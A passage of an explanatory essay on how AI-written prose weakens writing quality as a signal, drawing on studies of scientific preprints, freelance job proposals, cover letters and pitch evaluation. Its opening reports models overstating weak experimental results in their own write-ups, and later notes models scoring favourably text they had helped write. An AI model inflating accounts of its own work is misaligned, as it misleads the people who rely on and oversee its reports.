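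The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

This is a single task, so it can't show how often models exaggerate in general. Human researchers oversell their results too, and a fair comparison would need their accounts of equally disappointing experiments. But the test does show that a model can produce a competent research report about work that largely failed. Someone who read the report without looking at the measurements would have come away with the wrong idea.

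The two results from October 2026 are compatible. Microsoft's system gave an answer that others marked, while the models in Epoch AI's test were in effect marking their own work. A model may be very good at producing answers but unreliable at marking them, and its prose will be fluent in both tasks.

### What a reader can use instead of prose

A reader who can't judge an answer directly can look at how often the model has been right about similar questions. The questions need to be closely similar, because a model that ranks high overall can still fall short on particular tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models that ranked highest on its general index of ability.

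No single hallucination rate describes a model. In the persuasion experiments, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate varied between 62% and 78% depending on one instruction. A measured rate also applies only to the version tested. Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o enough to lower its accuracy in those conversations by more than 12 points, without changing the name users saw. Results from last year may be too pessimistic about a current model in one field and too optimistic in another.

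Sources are a second basis for trust, but only if someone opens them. The judges in the study by Wen and colleagues saw invented quotations, and also real passages that the model had picked to support a wrong answer. The real passages are harder to catch because the quotation is accurate, so the reader has to check the text around it. A link to the exact paragraph lets the reader do this in about a minute, while a list of 40 references with no page numbers mostly just makes the writing look more polished.

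Some work can be checked without judging the text. A program can be run against tests, though the same study shows that three or four easy ones are not enough. In mathematics, a computer program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, even if the proof is thousands of lines long or comes from a model that has often bluffed. The checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a person still has to check that this statement means what the accompanying English says.

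## Records from hiring and scientific publishing

Editors and employers have long used the quality of the writing to help decide which papers and applicants deserve a closer look. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone could produce good writing with little effort. Large databases of scientific papers and job applications cover the years before and after the release, so researchers can see whether good writing had been a useful sign of a strong paper or applicant, and how readers reacted once it was easy to fake.

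### Complex prose in scientific papers

For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three archives, one for physics, mathematics and computing, another for biology, and a third for the social sciences and law.

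To find papers written with a model's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten versions. They counted a later abstract as model-assisted if its vocabulary was close enough to that of the rewritten ones. This method detects abstracts that keep the model's wording but almost certainly misses those that were heavily edited.

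They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Adding a syllable to every tenth word lowers the readability score about as much as adding eight words to every sentence, so the formula is very sensitive to long words. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the score's sign so that higher numbers meant more complex prose. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

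In all three archives, among papers with no detected model use, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published. Among model-assisted papers, the more complex ones were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared with promotional language and with present participial clauses, which Reinhart and colleagues found far more often in GPT-4o's prose than in people's.

Many things besides quality affect whether a preprint reaches a journal within a year or so. As a check, the researchers looked instead at the scores from 28,000 reviews of all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, including the rejected ones, and found the same pattern.

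Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine prose often disguises weak research. But authors chose whether to use a model, so the study can't establish what caused the reversal. In assisted abstracts, complexity may partly reflect how much of the model's wording the authors kept, and authors who paste in an abstract without revising it may be careless with their data too. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked the papers down. Whichever explanation is right, long words in an assisted paper were a bad sign, at least with the models of 2023 and early 2024.

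Complexity is also very different from good writing in Graham's sense. "Pharmacological administration induced somnolence" scores higher on this measure than "The drug put the mice to sleep", though most editors would prefer the second. The study therefore shows that a rule of thumb particular to academic prose fails, but it provides little evidence about whether well-made sentences go with correct ideas.

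Editors also have more papers to sort. After their first detected use of a model, authors posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who had not used one, depending on the archive. Models may not have caused all of that increase, since a researcher in a busy spell is more likely both to try a model and to post more papers. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) cites a rise of about 42% in submissions to the journal *Organization Science* after ChatGPT's release.

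*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how this could be a problem even if the average paper is no worse. An editor starts with features visible at a glance when deciding how much reviewing each submission gets. If models make those features less informative, scarce reviewing time goes to the wrong papers. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help by checking methods and claims. Such reviewers would have to do better than the models tested by Li and colleagues, which gave papers higher scores after another model had merely reworded them.

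### What employers paid for in an application

Some of the most detailed records of hiring come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

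A language model scored the proposals on nine criteria, for up to 18 points. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the job description and understood the task. The other four were relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear and mostly grammatical English, and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost word for word from another by the same freelancer got no tailoring points.

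Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. The value of each point fell proportionally more, from about $9 off the bid to about $3, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points.

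When Galdin and Silbert separated tailoring from the other four criteria in the data from before ChatGPT, they found that tailoring clearly helped freelancers get hired, but they could not detect any benefit from the other four combined. Good English was only one of those four, so it may have had some value of its own. Still, the signal that later stopped working was mostly evidence that somebody had read the job description.

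The average freelancer applied within a minute and a half of opening the job post. But the same freelancer wrote more tailored proposals when they spent more time. Among the people hired, each extra point in the proposal's score went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the job would end in a five-star rating. This fits Spence's theory of costly signals.

In the later period, the proposal's score no longer predicted whether a job would end with a five-star rating, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. The time freelancers spent on the application still predicted this almost as well as before. Effort still mattered, but employers could no longer see it in the text. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored, perhaps because editing removed details that the tool had taken from the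 job post.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how much damage losing this signal could do. They used data from before ChatGPT to infer each freelancer's ability and costs from the bid and the time spent applying. They then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired people from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and people from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

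Those changes were simulated, not observed in real hiring. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave it some weight, so the figures are closer to a worst case for this one effect than to a description of what happened. The freelancers' ability is also an estimate, since nobody tested their coding.

### Whether employers hired worse workers

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the launch of Freelancer.com's AI tool on 19 April 2023. With one click, the tool wrote a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids for programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. They measured how closely a proposal was tailored to a job by the keywords it shared with the job post, giving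 rare words more weight, so the measure ignores style.

Before the launch, a proposal had on average about a 7% chance of a callback, meaning that the employer started a private chat with the applicant. The chance was about half a percentage point higher for a proposal one standard deviation more tailored. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

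Proposals written without the tool also lost much of their value. Their link with callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for proposals that used the tool. Some of the proposals written without it may have come from ChatGPT, but freelancers who still wrote carefully by hand presumably lost out too, because employers couldn't tell their work from the tool's.

Employers who had hired someone on the site in the months before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't. The link fell by about half for experienced employers and by just over a quarter for the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers who knew what applications used to look like noticed the change more easily.

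Despite this, they found no discernible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, and wages stayed stable. That seems hard to reconcile with a 19% fall in the hiring of the most able workers.

| | Galdin and Silbert | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before | January 2021 to November 2022 | January to April 2023 |
| After | To July 2024 | April to September 2023 |
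| Value of tailoring | $26 → $15 off the bid | Link with callbacks down 52% |
| Value of reputation | $28 → $46 off the bid | Link with callbacks up 22% |
| Share of jobs filled | Down 3% | No discernible change |
| Job completion | Down 1% | No discernible change |
| Top and bottom fifths of ability | 19% fewer and 14% more hires, simulated | Not measured |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The real hiring and completion rates in Galdin and Silbert's records barely moved either. Even in their simulation, the share of jobs filled fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%, because employers still hired somebody. We therefore can't tell from a steady hiring rate whether employers picked the right person.

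Completion is a better test, since one would expect weaker freelancers to abandon more jobs, but it is still crude. A freelancer who finishes a mediocre website has completed the job, and weaker programmers could also have used ChatGPT to write the code. The study periods also differ. Cui and colleagues' data begin seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, so they measured the effect of a more convenient tool in a market that already had ChatGPT, and only for five months.

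Employers may also have found a decent replacement for proposals in the reputation score that Freelancer.com gives each worker, based on past jobs and reviews. Galdin and Silbert's records from before ChatGPT imply that a reputation score one standard deviation higher went with roughly an 8-point higher chance of a five-star finish, compared with about 4 points for the proposal. They report that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, but that figure covers only the kind of ability their method could infer from the effort put into proposals. Reputation may therefore be better evidence than the 3% suggests, which would help explain why completion held steady.

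### Whether evaluators can pick out the experts

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which the researchers knew the truth about each applicant, which the website's records don't include. Some of the 343 participants had experience in either data science or management consulting, and wrote job applications for both fields. The others had experience in either retail or education start-ups, and wrote business pitches for both. Half the texts therefore came from someone without the relevant experience. Participants wrote every text first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, who had hired or invested in these fields, estimated the probability that each author had the relevant experience, knowing which texts ChatGPT had helped to write.

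The evaluators were poor judges even without ChatGPT. Across both versions, when they put the probability that the author had the experience above 80%, the author had it 54% of the time. When they put it at 20% or less, the author had it 44% of the time. The researchers scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth. The evaluators averaged 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

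The rise from 0.30 to 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, a 4% to 9% loss of accuracy, comes from logarithmic measures of the evaluators' uncertainty and errors. The logarithm of the error gives a lot of weight to estimates that were nearly right. With ChatGPT, fewer estimates were nearly right (617 instead of 703), but slightly fewer were badly wrong (515 instead of 546). ChatGPT seems to have reduced the evaluators' decisiveness more than their accuracy. They also said they would pay about $39 for a background check or market research, compared with $37 without ChatGPT.

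A model does not have to make judging harder. In the paper's theory, the quality of a pitch is the sum of four things:

quality = effort + expertise + help from AI + chance

Let ρ be the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. The average squared error of an ideal evaluator is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise. If ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, this error would rise from 75% to 91% of the variance. If AI helps experts and novices about equally, or helps novices a little more, ρ falls. If it helps experts much more, their pitches stand out and ρ rises.

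Cowgill and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT's effect on evaluators' accuracy depended on where the writers came from. When they came from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and evaluators' errors rose by roughly 19% on a logarithmic measure. When they came from other countries, it helped experts more, and errors fell by roughly 16%. The researchers suggest that an experienced teacher whose English is weak still knows the English names of classroom software, so she can steer ChatGPT better than a novice can. This is tentative, because evaluators' uncertainty did not differ clearly between the two groups.

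### Better cover letters, same chance of an interview

Cover letters matter more for full-time graduate jobs than for small coding jobs. For *Labor Market Signals*, in spring 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and the researchers blocked it for the rest. Two of that company's recruiters marked each letter without knowing about the experiment.

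Letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. The students' chances of an interview did not detectably improve. The gains came mainly in the introduction and closing paragraph, but recruiters' decisions depended most on how well students explained their motivation and how clearly they wrote. Although most students asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, recruiters' marks for it did not clearly rise.

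The marks for clarity showed no definite improvement either, although ChatGPT cut language errors by more than a third. It also used longer words, and the letters became about 12% harder to read on the Flesch scale.

The weakest letters improved most, by about 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the range, which narrowed the gap between good and bad letters. The website's AI tool also narrowed the gap between proposals, because it most helped the freelancers who had tailored theirs least. The researchers had ChatGPT mark the letters too, and it gave higher scores to the ones it had helped with. A company that screens applications with a similar model could therefore reward the improvements its own recruiters care least about.

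In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each marked five of the letters. Some had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and they were right 49% of the time. Others knew which letters had had help. They didn't mark those letters down, but they rated strong letters by unaided students about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the guessing recruiters did. This finding rests on only two unaided letters, so it needs repeating. If it holds, students who write well without help would benefit from proving it. Just saying so wouldn't be enough, because recruiters can't tell whether they are lying.

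### How far effort and ability stand in for truth

None of these records directly measures whether well-written claims are more often true. Reviewers' scores and publication decisions show what experts thought of a paper, and those experts rarely repeat the experiments. They may reject a sound study because its question is dull, or accept a false result because it is exciting.

On Freelancer.com, the outcome was whether the employer was satisfied with the work, which doesn't show whether the proposal was true. A freelancer might claim seven years' experience, have two, and still build a good website, and a careful, honest applicant may overestimate what she can do. Effort is some evidence of truth, because someone who has read the job post is less likely to misdescribe the task, but the description of the task is only a small part of what a proposal claims.

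Cowgill and colleagues came closest to testing truth, because their evaluators had to judge a fact about the author. But the researchers told the novices to write as if they were experts, so the experiment measured how well readers detect people trying to mislead them, which is harder than judging an honest memo from a colleague.

Where ability does matter for truth, it matters mostly because able people make fewer mistakes. A good engineer's report is more likely to be right, so anything that identifies good engineers gives some reason to believe their reports. But a written proposal is an imperfect guide to ability, and able people are sometimes wrong. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, the correlation between the proposal's score and the freelancer's estimated ability was 0.55, which leaves about 70% of the variation in ability unexplained.

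### The turn to reputation and who loses by it

Both studies of Freelancer.com found that employers who stopped relying on the writing looked more at the writer's record. Cui and colleagues found this only for callbacks, and reputation counted no more than before in final job offers. Kusumegi and colleagues expect the same shift in science, with editors relying more on authors' reputations and institutions, but they did not measure whether it has begun.

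An applicant's work record is harder to fake than a proposal, so employers have good reason to use it, but this hurts applicants who don't have one yet. In Galdin and Silbert's later period, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site, and they sent about a fifth of all applications. A skilled newcomer could once make up for an empty profile by writing a proposal that showed she understood the task. Now her proposal may look like one produced with a single click, and she can't get a first review until someone hires her.

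The problem may be worse outside freelancing websites. Freelancer.com displays past work and reviews next to every bid, so employers had other evidence to judge applicants by. Cui and colleagues point out that people applying for their first job or to a university have less of this evidence to offer. An admissions office that stops trusting essays might give more weight to the applicant's school, which depends more on where someone grew up than on their ability.

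Researchers who write in a second language seem to have gained most from language models. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers after they began using a model, depending on the archive. For authors with European-looking names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was between 24% and 46%. Names are a rough guide to first language, and the number of papers doesn't measure their quality. But the difference is what one would expect if having to write in English had slowed some researchers down.

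A model that fixes the grammar also keeps reviewers from taking these authors' awkward English as evidence of weak research. This would help less if editors then judged papers by the university's name, since many of them work at places that editors in Europe and America don't know well.

Some alternatives don't depend on prose or prestige. *Certification under Cheap Generation* mentions a pilot in which reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, and agreed more about quality. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers hire someone for the first tenth of a job and see how it goes before offering the rest. A newcomer with no reviews could pass that test. The trial would take some of the employer's time and money, and it works better for a website built a page at a time than for a job that takes months to show results.
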